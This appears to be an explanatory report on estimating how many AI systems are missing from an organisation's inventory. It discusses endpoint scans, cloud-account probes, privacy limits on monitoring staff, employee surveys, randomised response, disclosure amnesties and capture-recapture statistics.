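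Hourly scans of office computers could likewise miss a program that runs on a schedule. If the program runs for five minutes from ten past every hour and the scanner checks on the hour, the scanner will never find it. With one scan at a random minute of each hour, the chance of finding it would be about 8% per scan, 50% after eight scans and 88% after 24. Agent Detector is designed to scan two minutes after an employee logs on and then every hour, so its schedule isn't random.

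The 38% chance of detection applies only to an agent that is working the whole time. If its owner uses it for one hour of an eight-hour day, a scan at a random moment of the day has about a 5% chance of finding it. If a checker scans 300 randomly chosen laptops once each at that detection rate and finds no unregistered agents, the upper limit on the share of laptops that have one is about 20%. The limit would be 1% if every scan were certain to detect an agent.

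Some model services are also recognisable only for a short time. When a provider shares addresses through a content-delivery network, the detector can identify the service only while the provider's name is in the DNS cache, where it stays for one to five minutes. In one test, 12 agents each stayed connected to such a provider for six minutes while the detector scanned every 15 seconds. It identified the service in 168 of 288 scans, and never after 295 seconds. If an agent keeps one connection open for an hour and nothing else on the laptop looks up the provider's name, a single scan at a random moment in that hour has at most about an 8% chance of identifying the service. The scans in the main test all took place within seconds of an agent's start, when identification was most likely.

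Continuous logging would catch more of these cases. Windows can record each program launch, network connection and name lookup as it happens, along with the program responsible. Canale and Soulis didn't test this. Continuous logging produces much more data, and by itself it doesn't show what is installed or how it is set up.

### Looking inside a cloud account

If an engineer runs a model in the organisation's cloud account, the account's records may be the best evidence of it. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that reads such records automatically and compares them with the inventory.

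A demonstration dated 6 April 2026 queried Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, in one of Amazon's regions. It scanned 31 available models and found that four were active in the account. One of the four, a classification model given extra training for the company's own purposes, was missing from the inventory. The missing share is one in four active models, because the 31 include models the company could have used but didn't. This figure covers only one region of one service and doesn't show how many purposes each model served.

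The account may not have belonged to a real company. Bandara and colleagues describe its owner, Acme Financial Services Pty Ltd, as a mid-sized financial firm, but they also call the account a "representative enterprise workspace". Acme is a common name for made-up companies, and nothing in their evaluation shows that this one exists. The demonstration illustrates how such a probe would report an omission, but it isn't evidence of how often companies leave models off their inventories.

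The proposed software would also read the logs of LangSmith and Datadog, two services that developers use to record what their AI systems do. If a system appeared in the logs but not in the inventory, the software would create an entry and ask an administrator to review it. Bandara and colleagues argue that such logs give a more complete inventory than any list people keep by hand. But the logs cover only systems that developers have connected to one of these services, and someone experimenting with a new model may not have connected it.

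If the software automatically adds every system in the logs to the inventory, the inventory improves, but the same logs can no longer be used to test whether it is complete. A checker who samples from them will find every system listed, even if the inventory lacks many systems that don't appear in the logs. The checker would need another source, such as invoices.

### Privacy limits on monitoring staff

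Records that show an AI system is in use usually also contain information about the person using it. In the demonstration of AI Trust OS, a search of 2,847 log records reportedly found 43 email addresses and 112 full names. Bandara and colleagues say their software takes in no prompt content, but it is hard to see how it could count names in a log without reading the text.

In the EU, an employer needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to scan employees' laptops. Canale and Soulis think the basis will typically be the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems. Consent is rarely suitable, because employees can't easily refuse. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest when they perform their official tasks, so a ministry testing its inventory this way would need a different basis.

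The employer must also tell staff about the monitoring and collect no more data than it needs. For a program that scans every laptop every hour, the authors advise assuming that a formal assessment of the privacy risks is necessary. In France, employers must tell employees about a tool before using it to collect personal information about them. French companies with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before introducing a means of monitoring staff. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive.

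Agent Detector doesn't read prompts, conversations or file contents, and it ignores browser connections. If it finds a key for an AI service, it records that the key exists but not the key itself. It never blocks programs, but when it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice with the company's AI policy, which the user has to acknowledge. The notice returns after every scan until the agent is gone. Microsoft, by contrast, says in the guidance for its own discovery tool that "end users are not notified or affected".

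These choices don't remove the problem entirely. The paper points out that hourly results add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent. A report without names can still be personal data, because a laptop usually has only one user. A scan takes about 0.15 seconds, so a company could easily run one every ten minutes and catch more of the agents that come and go, but the timeline would be six times as detailed.

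The notice could also affect a test of the inventory, because an employee who sees it may register the agent or stop using it. A second scan would then find fewer unregistered systems than there were at the start. The detector has a silent mode that shows no notice. Canale and Soulis propose that the company first inform and consult its staff, then use this mode on a pilot group for a few weeks and report only total counts.

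A checker can estimate how many laptops have unregistered systems by scanning a random sample over a fixed period, without monitoring everyone all the time. The estimate must account for the scans' low chance of detecting a system. Total counts are enough for the estimate, but to add a missing entry to the inventory, someone has to ask the laptop's user what the system is for.

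## Surveys of the people who use AI

A Home Depot employee in Florida asks an AI assistant on his own phone about electrical supplies roughly once an hour, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the phone uses its own mobile connection, the company has no invoice, network log or program on its computers that would reveal this, but it could find out by asking him.

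Employees can also explain what they use a tool for, which logs and invoices rarely show. However, a survey counts people and habits, so a checker has to convert its results into a list of systems to compare them with the inventory.

### From answers to inventory entries

The question "Do you use AI at work?" produces a percentage but no inventory entries. To get entries, the checker has to ask for details:

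| Question | Why the checker needs it |
|---|---|
| Which product, and whose account? | to look it up in the inventory and find use that left no purchase record |
| For what task? | to separate two uses of one product |
| What data goes in? | to decide how urgent the case is |
| How often, and when last? | to tell a running system from a single experiment |
| On which device? | to see whether logs or scans could have found it |

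People will answer such questions even about use they hide from others. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) describes an online survey in which 112 of 180 chatbot users said they had used one secretly. They named the service, the task and the people they hid their use from, and the researchers collected 125 usable cases. Employees may be less open if their employer is asking.

Suppose a checker surveys 100 randomly chosen employees at a company of 1,000, and 55 report using AI. When the checker groups their answers by product and task, there might be only 14 different uses. If nine are in the inventory, the other five are candidate entries, and the checker still has to confirm that each one is running and that the listing rule covers it.

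Surveying a sample of people is much more likely to reveal popular systems than rare ones. If 40 of the 1,000 employees use a system, the chance that at least one of them is among the 100 surveyed is about 99%. If only one person uses it, the chance is 10%. If each user has only a 50% chance of mentioning the system, the chances of finding it fall to about 87% and 5%.

Employees also can't report AI they never see, such as a program on a server that decides which customers get a discount. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares face-to-face interviews with European workers in 2024 with a survey of firms in the same year, which IT managers usually answered. In some industries and countries, many firms reported AI but few workers did, probably because the AI ran in the background. In fewer cases, many workers reported using generative AI but relatively few firms reported any, possibly because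 staff used tools their managers didn't know about. A checker would therefore want to survey both groups.

### The Melbourne and KPMG study

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid part of the cost.

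Each country's sample had between 1,001 and 1,098 people, recruited from online research panels and matched to the national population by age, gender and region. People over 65 were hard to reach in eight countries, and respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than the national population. About 32,000 of the respondents had jobs. The samples are reasonable for comparing countries, but they don't represent individual industries and can't show what happens in any particular company. Since every country contributed about 1,000 people, Estonia counts about as much as India in the overall figures.

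The best-known results are easy to misread without the definitions:

| Result | Share of whom | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 58% regularly use AI at work | all workers | anyone who uses it at least every few months |
| 44% have used AI against their employer's policies | workers who use AI | 13% who did so rarely |
| 61% have avoided revealing their use | workers who use AI | 19% who did so rarely |
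| 70% use free public tools | workers who use AI | people who also use their employer's tools |

Of all workers, 31% used AI weekly or daily, and 73% used it at least occasionally. In that larger group, 44% had broken a policy, which is about 32% of all workers.

None of these figures measures the share of systems missing from an inventory. An employee who pastes customer data into an approved chatbot may be breaking a policy even though the chatbot is on the inventory. If an organisation has no AI policy, an employee could use ten unlisted tools without breaking any AI policy. Almost a fifth of the workers didn't know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI, so they could hardly say whether they had complied with it.

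Gillespie and colleagues also found that uploading sensitive or copyrighted material to public tools was most common where employers had banned generative AI. In those workplaces, 67% of AI users said they had done it, compared with 33% where there was no policy. These percentages count only people who use AI, and under a ban those are mostly people willing to break it. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective, but a ban could greatly reduce the number of users and still produce a high percentage among those who remain.

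### Newer surveys

Gallup has more recent figures for the United States and publishes its method. In August 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and weights the answers to match the US adult population by gender, age, race, ethnicity, education and region.

Survey results seem to depend heavily on the method. Gillespie and colleagues reported that between 58% and 66% of workers in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia used AI at least occasionally in late 2024. Gallup's figure for the US was 40% in the second quarter of 2025, according to HR Dive. Use is unlikely to have fallen by 18 points in a few months. Gillespie and colleagues included self-employed people, worded the question differently and drew on online panels, whose members may be keener on technology than most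 workers.

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that 74% of the public-sector workers it surveyed in both the US and the EU used some form of AI, as did 61% in the UK and 91% in South Africa. The US figure is well above Gallup's for American employees in general, even though government was among the sectors with the lowest use in the Melbourne study. Part of the gap may come from asking about more kinds of AI, since the US figure for generative AI alone was 70%.

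Gallup's data also give a rough idea of how much AI use employers haven't organised. While 53% of employees used AI, only 49% said their organisation had introduced it. At least 4% of employees therefore used AI without knowing of any official AI at work. The share could be as high as 51%, because Gallup's summary doesn't show how far the two groups overlap.

### Who answers and what they count as AI

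People who like AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports on a study advertised as "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", in which 85% of the 960 participants had used ChatGPT. The paper concludes that the advertised title probably attracted people already familiar with the technology. In a company, an invitation to an "AI survey" could also put off employees who are using AI against the rules. A neutral title such as "software survey" would be safer.

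Suppose a company surveys all 1,000 employees, 400 respond, and 200 of those say they use AI. The true share could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the others use it, to 80%, if they all do. Reminders may help, and the checker could also interview a random 60 of the 600 people who didn't respond. If 12 of the 60 use AI, an estimated 120 of the 600 do, and the company-wide estimate becomes 320 out of 1,000, or 32%.

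Survey results also depend on which teams are asked. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) reports on eleven teams at one software organisation. In the ten teams that received the standard form, the share of respondents reporting frequent use ranged from one in five to five in seven. In the eleventh, which received a different form, 31 of 33 respondents reported frequent use. The study can't separate the effect of the form from that of the team, and it doesn't generalise to the whole organisation.

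Respondents may also disagree about what AI is. Gillespie and colleagues gave their respondents a definition and asked only about intentional use, so that a spam filter wouldn't count. Even so, 45% of the workers who used AI named voice assistants such as Siri among their main AI tools for work. Others may not think of the "summarise" button in a word processor as AI. Instead of asking about "AI" in general, a checker could list products and features and ask which ones people have used in the past month, with space to add others.

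In 2025 Gallup added "don't know" as an answer to its question about whether an employer had introduced AI, so it warns that later results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

### When people hide their use

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that it may have lowered their figures on improper use, although their survey was anonymous. The bias also makes trends hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that in polls for WalkMe, a software company, the share of US workers who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5% in a year. Workers may have done this less often or become less willing to admit it.

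One way around this is to ask people about others' use. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students the same questions about themselves and their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Imas explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that the most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for others was four to five days.

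Since the students are each other's peers, the two figures should roughly agree if everyone answers honestly and knows what others do. Ling, Kale and Imas attribute the gap mainly to social desirability bias. In a second survey, they asked students to explain the results, and the students mostly mentioned shame and fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago. But those students had just been told about the gap, and they couldn't know how many others had lied. Students may also overestimate their peers' use because they notice and talk about the classmates who use AI most.

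Results from other surveys vary. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at one college, who estimated that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork. This was close to the 62.0% who reported using it at least occasionally themselves. In *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025), about 75% of students reported using it on homework at least occasionally, but only half thought that three-quarters or more of their peers did. If guesses about peers can be too high or too low, the gap between those guesses and people's own answers can't be used to measure lying.

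In the Melbourne study, 47% of AI users said they had used AI inappropriately at work, and 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. Both figures can be accurate, since many colleagues may notice one person's misuse. For an inventory, a more useful question may be "Which AI tools do people in your department use?" Employees can answer without admitting anything about their own use, and the checker gets product names to follow up.

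### Randomised response and list experiments

Statisticians have designed survey methods that protect people who tell the truth. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) traces one of these, randomised response, to a 1965 paper by Warner. In a simple version, each employee secretly tosses a coin before answering whether they use an unapproved AI tool. They say "yes" if it lands heads and answer honestly if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin.

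If u is the true share of users, the expected share of "yes" answers is

1/2 + u/2

If 70% say "yes", then u is 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 40%.

The coin makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 honest respondents and a true share of 40%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for a direct question and almost 6 for the coin method. The coin method would need about 3,500 respondents to reach 3 points. The method also fails if people don't trust it. If one employee in ten always says "no", even when the coin requires a "yes", the share of "yes" answers falls from 70% to 63%, and the estimate drops from 40% to 26%.

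In a list experiment, the checker randomly divides employees into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I took a train this week", and reports only how many are true. The other sees the same three plus "I have used an AI tool that my employer hasn't approved". If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.9, the difference of 0.4 suggests that 40% of employees have used such a tool. *Hidden Topics* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind this estimate: the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and people report their totals honestly. The checker should also choose harmless statements so that few people agree with all three, because an answer of four reveals that the person has used an unapproved tool.

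This method needs even more people. With 1,000 respondents in two equal groups, the margin of error is about 12 points if the counts of harmless items have a standard deviation of 0.9. With 200 respondents, it is about 27 points, so the method would be useless at a small company.

Both techniques can show how far to trust the answers to a direct question. If 25% of staff admit to unapproved use when asked directly and the coin method gives 40%, the direct survey has probably missed a good deal of unapproved use, and the checker should put more effort into logs and invoices. Neither technique can add an entry to the inventory, because neither identifies the tools.

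### Answers compared with chat records

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied whether paid research participants on the platform Prolific had ever used AI to help complete a study. They measured this with a direct question, a list experiment and chat records.

In July 2026, researchers randomly assigned 2,500 people to either a direct question or a list experiment. To improve precision, they showed each person in the list experiment two different lists, only one of which included the statement about AI.

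| Method | People | Had used AI on a study | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 504 | 11.3% | 8.7% to 14.3% |
| List experiment | 1,996 | 14.2% | 9.7% to 18.7% |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | 408 | 68.4% | not reported |

The list experiment had four times as many respondents as the direct question, but its estimate had a wider interval. At that rate, it would need about ten times as many respondents as the direct question to be equally precise. The difference between the two estimates was small enough to be due to chance.

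The chat histories came from a separate group who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, as did about 63% of the people surveyed. If the donors were typical of weekly users, at least 43% of those surveyed would have used AI on a study, nearly four times as many as said they had.

Many people who answered "no" may have forgotten using AI. The donors had completed an average of about 1,700 studies each during the period covered, and AI assistance appeared in only 1% of these submissions. Only 13.5% of donors had used it on at least 2% of their submissions, so people who answered "no" may have been thinking of their usual habits. Concealment is probably not the main explanation, because the list experiment protected people who had something to hide and still gave a low figure.

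The 68.4% may also be too high for the people surveyed. Sehgal and colleagues had selected experienced participants, who had more opportunities to use AI at least once. They used a language model to classify conversations that took place during a study, and its labels matched human judgment on 88 of the 100 such submissions checked. Donors had an average of 31 submissions that overlapped with a ChatGPT conversation. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would mislabel almost half of the people who had 31 overlaps but had never used AI on a study. But the figure could instead be too low, because three-quarters of the donors also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers didn't have.

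People also misremember what they use AI for. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people described their chatbot use before donating their chat histories, and only 12 correctly identified their most frequent kind of use. A checker who needs to record what a system is used for could ask employees to look through their recent conversations before answering, without asking them to share those conversations.

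Office telemetry, unlike these chat histories, usually misses private phones. A workplace survey could give a higher figure than the network logs if many employees use AI on their phones, or a lower one if they forget or hide what they do on company laptops. Verizon's figure of 45% regular use on corporate devices doesn't confirm Gallup's 53%, or vice versa, because the two cover different workers and define use differently.

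### Disclosure amnesties

An employer can also promise not to punish staff who report unapproved AI by a certain date. To be credible, the promise should specify which uses it covers, who will see the reports, and whether people may keep using the tool in the meantime. Employees who expect to lose a useful tool the next day may stay silent even if they won't be punished.

There is little direct evidence on whether such amnesties work. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested something similar with paid survey participants. They asked them whether they had used a chatbot to answer and promised that admitting it wouldn't affect their pay. They also recorded copying, pasting and typing. On Prolific, a platform for paid online tasks, nobody admitted using a chatbot, although the recordings suggested that a small share (under 10%) had. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a similar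 platform, about 39% admitted it, while the recordings suggested that more than 80% had used one.

The promise evidently didn't persuade everyone. But Xu and Malkin had no comparison group without the promise, so they couldn't tell whether it helped. They also couldn't confirm which answers a chatbot had written.

Even if an employer promises not to penalize people for disclosing AI use, their colleagues may still think less of them. In an experiment with 961 US office workers, the software company Atlassian found that people rating identical work were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend someone for a prominent project if that person had disclosed using AI. Students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) hid their AI use from classmates as well as instructors, sometimes by closing tabs or dimming the screen. Confidential reports to the inventory team would probably work better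 than a form that a line manager has to approve.

A large organisation could test whether an amnesty increases reporting by promising one to a randomly chosen half of its departments and sending the rest an ordinary request for inventory entries. If 20 departments with the promise reported 30 new systems and 20 without it reported ten, the promise probably helped, unless one or two unusual departments caused the difference. The checker would still need invoices or logs to see how many systems neither group had reported. To estimate how incomplete the inventory originally was, the checker should also keep a copy from before the amnesty, because systems reported during it would no longer show up as missing.

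## Estimating what every source missed by comparing lists

Purchase records, network logs and staff surveys each miss some AI systems, and some systems appear in none of them. A checker can estimate how many systems all the sources missed from how much the sources overlap. The more systems two lists made in different ways have in common, the fewer there probably are left to find.

Statisticians call this capture-recapture, because biologists use it to count animals. *Capture-Recapture in the 2012 Census of Agriculture*, a beginner's guide from the US agriculture department's statistics service (NASS), explains it with a fishing example. An angler catches 100 bass in a pond, tags them and puts them back. The next day the angler catches 50 bass, and 25 of them have tags. About half the bass in the pond therefore have tags. Since the angler tagged 100, there must be about 200 altogether, of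 which the angler has seen only 125.

### Two lists of AI systems

Suppose a company's purchases reveal 120 AI systems and its network records reveal 90, and 45 systems are on both lists.

| | In network records | Not in network records |
|---|---|---|
| In purchases | 45 | 75 |
| Not in purchases | 45 | unknown |

The purchases contain 45 of the 90 systems in the network records, or half. If they are just as likely to contain a system that the network records missed, they contain about half of all the company's AI systems. The total is then twice 120, or 240. With n₁ systems on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both, the estimate is

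N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two lists together contain 165 different systems, so about 75 are on neither. The checker can also get this number directly by multiplying the number of systems found only on one list by the number found only on the other, then dividing by the number found on both: 75 × 45 / 45 = 75.

This simple estimate tends to be a little too high when the lists are short, because an overlap that is too small by chance raises the estimate more than one that is too large by the same amount lowers it. The usual correction, Chapman's, adds one to the overlap. *Bias Correction in Multiple Systems Estimation* (Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker, 2025) gives the formula for the unseen number, which here is 75 × 45 / 46, or about 73. The total falls from 240 to about 238. If only two systems were on both lists, the correction would reduce the unseen number by a third.

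Even if the method's assumptions hold, the 95% range from chance alone is roughly 45 to 125 for the number of systems on neither list and about 210 to 290 for the total. The same calculation puts coverage at about 50% for the purchase records and about 69% for the two lists together.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies the method to deaths in the Gaza conflict and states four assumptions behind the two-list estimate: the population stays the same while both lists are made, records are matched without mistakes, every member has the same chance of being listed, and being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. A company's lists will probably violate all four to some extent.

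### Systems that had already stopped

Purchase records might cover a year and network logs only the last month. Suppose 30 of the 120 purchased systems had stopped running before the logs began. They couldn't have appeared in the logs, so including them makes the overlap look too small and the estimate too high. Without them, the estimate is 90 × 90 / 45, or 180 instead of 240. Subscriptions that nobody ever used also inflate the estimate.

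The simplest solution is to restrict both lists to systems that were running in the same month. *Wider applications for dual and multiple system estimation* (van der Heijden and Cruyff, 2020) describes ways to combine lists that cover different but overlapping periods, which are useful if the restriction would discard too many systems.

### Mistakes in matching

A match can be hard to spot when an invoice names a reseller and the network log shows only a server address. Suppose the checker overlooks ten of the 45 true matches, so that the overlap appears to be 35. The estimated total rises to 120 × 90 / 35, or about 309. Ten systems are now counted twice among those seen, and the estimated number of unseen systems rises from 75 to about 134. Ten false matches would instead lower the estimated total to about 196.

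ONS, the UK's national statistics office, used computers to match most of the records when it compared the 2021 census of England and Wales with a follow-up survey. A team of 50 people judged the difficult pairs. They judged each pair twice and got a third opinion if the two decisions differed. To estimate how many matches they had missed, staff searched again for 800 of the 12,221 people in the survey with no census match, and found 12. This implies about 184 missed matches in total, compared with roughly 448,000 correct ones.

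A company with 120 unmatched systems can search again for each one. Both lists also have to count the same unit.

### Systems that are easier to find

A large, official system usually has a contract, a budget and a company login, so it is likely to be on both lists. A small tool that one team uses now and then may be on neither. Suppose the company actually has 300 AI systems, 100 official and 200 informal:

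| | Official | Informal | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| In purchases | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| In network records | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| On both lists | 35 | 10 | 45 |

The last column has the same 120, 90 and 45 as before, so the checker would estimate 240 systems and miss 60. The official systems make up a third of the total but more than three-quarters of the overlap, which makes the lists look more thorough than they are.

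If the checker can tell the two kinds apart, estimating each separately gives the right answers, 70 × 50 / 35 = 100 and 50 × 40 / 10 = 200. NASS does the same with fish that are easy and hard to catch. Its separate estimates add up to 500, while a single calculation gives 413. However, small groups have small overlaps, which make the estimates less precise. With only ten informal systems on both lists, the estimate of 120 unseen informal systems has a range of roughly 55 to 265.

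Grouping helps only with differences the checker knows about. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) proves that with two lists, the estimate is too low in large populations if some members are easier to find than others and whatever makes them easier to find applies equally to both lists. In one of the paper's examples, the lists contain about 20% of the population and the estimate is only five-ninths of the true total.

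Public records have similar biases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts "track who publishes", because companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible.

The estimate excludes systems that could never appear on either list. NASS makes this point about farmers with something to hide, who avoid both the census and the survey. A model that an employee runs on a private laptop and never mentions would be a comparable case.

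### Lists that affect each other

Being on one list can also directly raise the chance of being on the other. When the purchasing office approves a chatbot, for example, the IT department may connect it to the company login and add it to the catalogue that IT uses to search network logs. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015) note that both the simple estimate and Chapman's are too low when one listing makes another more likely.

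The estimate of unseen systems depends on whether the two lists are independent. Among purchased systems, 45 are in the network records and 75 are not, so the odds of being in those records are 0.6. Another 45 systems are only in the network records. If the lists are independent, the odds are also 0.6 among systems that are not in the purchases, which gives 45 / 0.6, or 75, unseen systems. If purchased systems instead have three times the odds of the others, the odds among the others are 0.2, which gives 45 / 0.2, or 225, unseen systems and a total of 390.

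| Odds ratio between the lists | Unseen | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 203 |
| 1 (independent) | 75 | 240 |
| 2 | 150 | 315 |
| 3 | 225 | 390 |

All four rows fit the two lists equally well, so the data can't show which is right. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) uses a sensitivity analysis that recalculates the estimate for a range of odds ratios rather than recommending a single answer. It suggests that lists in human rights work are usually positively linked, which makes the estimates too low.

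Lists of AI systems can also overlap less than independent lists would, since free tools leave no purchase record and a contractor's AI may appear only in purchases. Suppose 30 of the 45 systems found only in the network records are free tools. They provide no information about how many paid systems the purchases missed, so the estimate for paid systems should exclude them. That leaves 60 systems in the network records, 45 of which are also among the 120 in the purchase records, for an estimate of 120 × 60 / 45, or 160 paid systems. The full total also includes the 30 free tools and an unknown number of others that the network records missed and the purchase records could not have included.

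### Adding a third list

A staff survey can help to estimate the link between purchases and network records. Suppose it reveals 78 systems, 33 of which were already on one of the other lists:

| Found in | Mentioned in the survey | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and network records | 9 | 36 |
| Purchases only | 15 | 60 |
| Network records only | 9 | 36 |
| Neither | 45 | unknown |

The survey found 33 of the 165 systems on the other lists, or 20%. If it also found 20% of the systems missing from those lists, the 45 new systems it found imply that 225 were missing. That leaves 180 systems that no list includes and brings the estimated total to 390. The purchase and network records can depend on each other without affecting this estimate, but the survey has to be independent of both.

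A system's chance of appearing on one list may depend on whether it is on another. Employees are more likely to remember a chatbot their company pays for than one they tried through a free account, so a staff survey will tend to find systems that are already in payment records. Statisticians therefore often use log-linear models, which allow each pair of lists to be linked. With three lists, they still have to assume that the link between any two is equally strong whether or not a system is on the third.

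In the table, the odds ratio between purchases and network records is (9 × 45) / (15 × 9), or 3, among systems mentioned in the survey. Under this assumption, it is also 3 among those not mentioned, so (36 × unknown) / (60 × 36) = 3 and the unknown number is 180. If the second odds ratio were 1, the unknown number would be 60 and the total 270. If it were 6, the unknown number would be 360 and the total 570. Nobody can check the second odds ratio, because calculating it requires the unknown number.

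The more flexible model also needs more data. If the survey is assumed independent of the other lists, the estimate of the unseen number is 180, with a 95% range of roughly 110 to 300. If every pair of lists may be linked, the estimate is still 180, but the range widens to roughly 50 to 610. Zult and colleagues' three-list version of Chapman's correction lowers the flexible model's estimate from 180 to 148.

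More lists don't necessarily solve the problem of unequal chances of being listed either. Binette and Steorts calculated the error for a population in which three-quarters of the members were on no list. Adding a third list to the first two reduced the error considerably, but adding up to three more made little further difference. Even with fairly modest differences between members, the estimate was about half the true number. With three or more lists, unequal chances can also make the estimate too high.

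A more cautious option is the lower bound that the statistician Anne Chao proposed in 1987. It uses the number of systems on exactly one list, f₁, and on exactly two, f₂. For three lists, it puts the unseen number at no less than

f₁² / (3 × f₂)

In the example, f₁ is 141 and f₂ is 60, so at least about 110 systems are unseen and the total is at least about 320. The method allows for some systems being much easier to find than others, as long as the three lists are about equally likely to find any given system and do so independently. If each list finds a different kind of system, as with free tools and contractors' AI, many systems will be on only one list and the estimated minimum may be higher than the true number. The estimate can also be too high by chance because the data are limited.

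### How statistics offices check a census

ONS used two lists in an established way when it matched the 2021 census with a follow-up survey. It ran the survey separately from the census, in a sample of areas. From the matched records, ONS estimated how likely the census was to have counted people with particular characteristics. If the chance was 95%, then 1,000 such people in the census represented about 1,053 in the population. The raw census count was 97% of the final estimate. The Office for Statistics Regulation considered the methods sound and noted that coverage was over 88% in every local authority.

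ONS says that full independence between the census and the survey is "not achievable". People who ignore the census may well ignore the survey too, which makes the estimate too low. To correct for this, ONS prepared a separate estimate of the number of households. It adjusted the figures for every local authority in 2011, but for only five in 2021.

The US farm census reduces the problem through the design of its survey. The census relies on a mailing list and forms that farmers fill in themselves. For the survey, interviewers look for every farm within a boundary marked on a map, whether or not it is on the mailing list. The survey covers only 0.6% of the country's land.

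A company could do something similar by choosing ten departments at random and having people who haven't seen the inventory search them thoroughly, using interviews, scans and a review of accounts. If they find 50 AI systems and 30 of those are in the inventory, the inventory contains about 60% of what such a search can find. This would cost more than comparing existing records, but the company would have much more control over how independent the two lists were.

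Records made for other purposes are harder to use. The UK Statistics Authority's *EAP202 Population stock estimates case study for 2021 and future directions* (2023) describes an attempt to correct a population dataset with the census follow-up survey. People who should not have been counted were a much bigger problem in the dataset than in the census. The resulting estimate was 5.9% above the official mid-year estimate for England and Wales, and the paper describes the figures as unlikely to be used in their current form.

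### The dispute over hidden populations

The strongest criticism of these methods comes from attempts to count victims of modern slavery. In 2014 the statistician Bernard Silverman estimated for the British government that the UK had between 10,000 and 13,000 victims. Police, charities and other organisations had recorded 2,744 people, but only 221 were on more than one list.

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”*, call the method "fatally flawed". Silverman had used the data to decide which lists were linked and then calculated the range as if that decision were certain. In simulations by Whitehead and colleagues, ranges made this way could contain the true number as little as 39% of the time instead of 95%. They also fitted another model, which included links among three lists, to the British data. It gave about 5,600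 victims, with a range of 4,400 to 7,500 that didn't overlap with Silverman's. They add that they have never seen an explanation of the three-list assumption that a non-statistician could judge.

ONS's *Modern slavery in the UK* (2020) concluded that there was no suitable method for counting victims accurately, and ONS advised against repeating the 2014 calculation.

Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*, arguing, according to Whitehead and colleagues, that the criticism would disqualify statistical modelling as a whole. Silverman (2019) re-examined the estimate himself in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*. He found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that the estimate depended on how the links between lists were modelled.

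Binette and Steorts tested the methods on groups whose size was already known. British local authorities, for example, had recorded 94 victims, 40 of whom were also on other lists. The researchers gave the methods only those 40 and checked how close the estimates came to 94. They did this with 11 groups from three countries, but left out one with no overlap when they summarised the results. The best method's 95% ranges contained the true number 90% of the time, and its estimates were typically about 16% too low, compared with about 40% for another method.

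These results are encouraging, but everyone in the test was on at least one list, so the test doesn't show how well the methods count people who avoid all of them. Binette and Steorts also found that a tiny change in one setting could raise the upper end of the British range from 15,000 to 30,000.

Landman and Brotherton, in *Why it is so hard to estimate the number of victims*, still count the method among the best available. They want the British authorities to stop merging several referrals of the same person into one record, because merging erases the overlap that the method needs. A company that combines its purchase, network and survey findings should likewise record which sources listed each system.

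Someone checking an AI inventory has some advantages over someone counting victims. The lists overlap more in the two-list example, where 27% of the systems seen are on both lists, compared with 8% of the victims on more than one. A company can also search a few departments thoroughly to test the estimate. But the choice of model matters just as much in both cases, so the checker should choose one before seeing the totals and publish the estimates from the reasonable alternatives too.

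### Uses in software and AI

No published work appears to use capture-recapture to test an inventory of AI systems. Software engineers have used the method to review designs since at least 1993, when a paper by Vander Wiel and Votta discussed it (USENIX, 2015). Several reviewers look for flaws in the same design, and the overlap between their findings indicates how many flaws they all missed.

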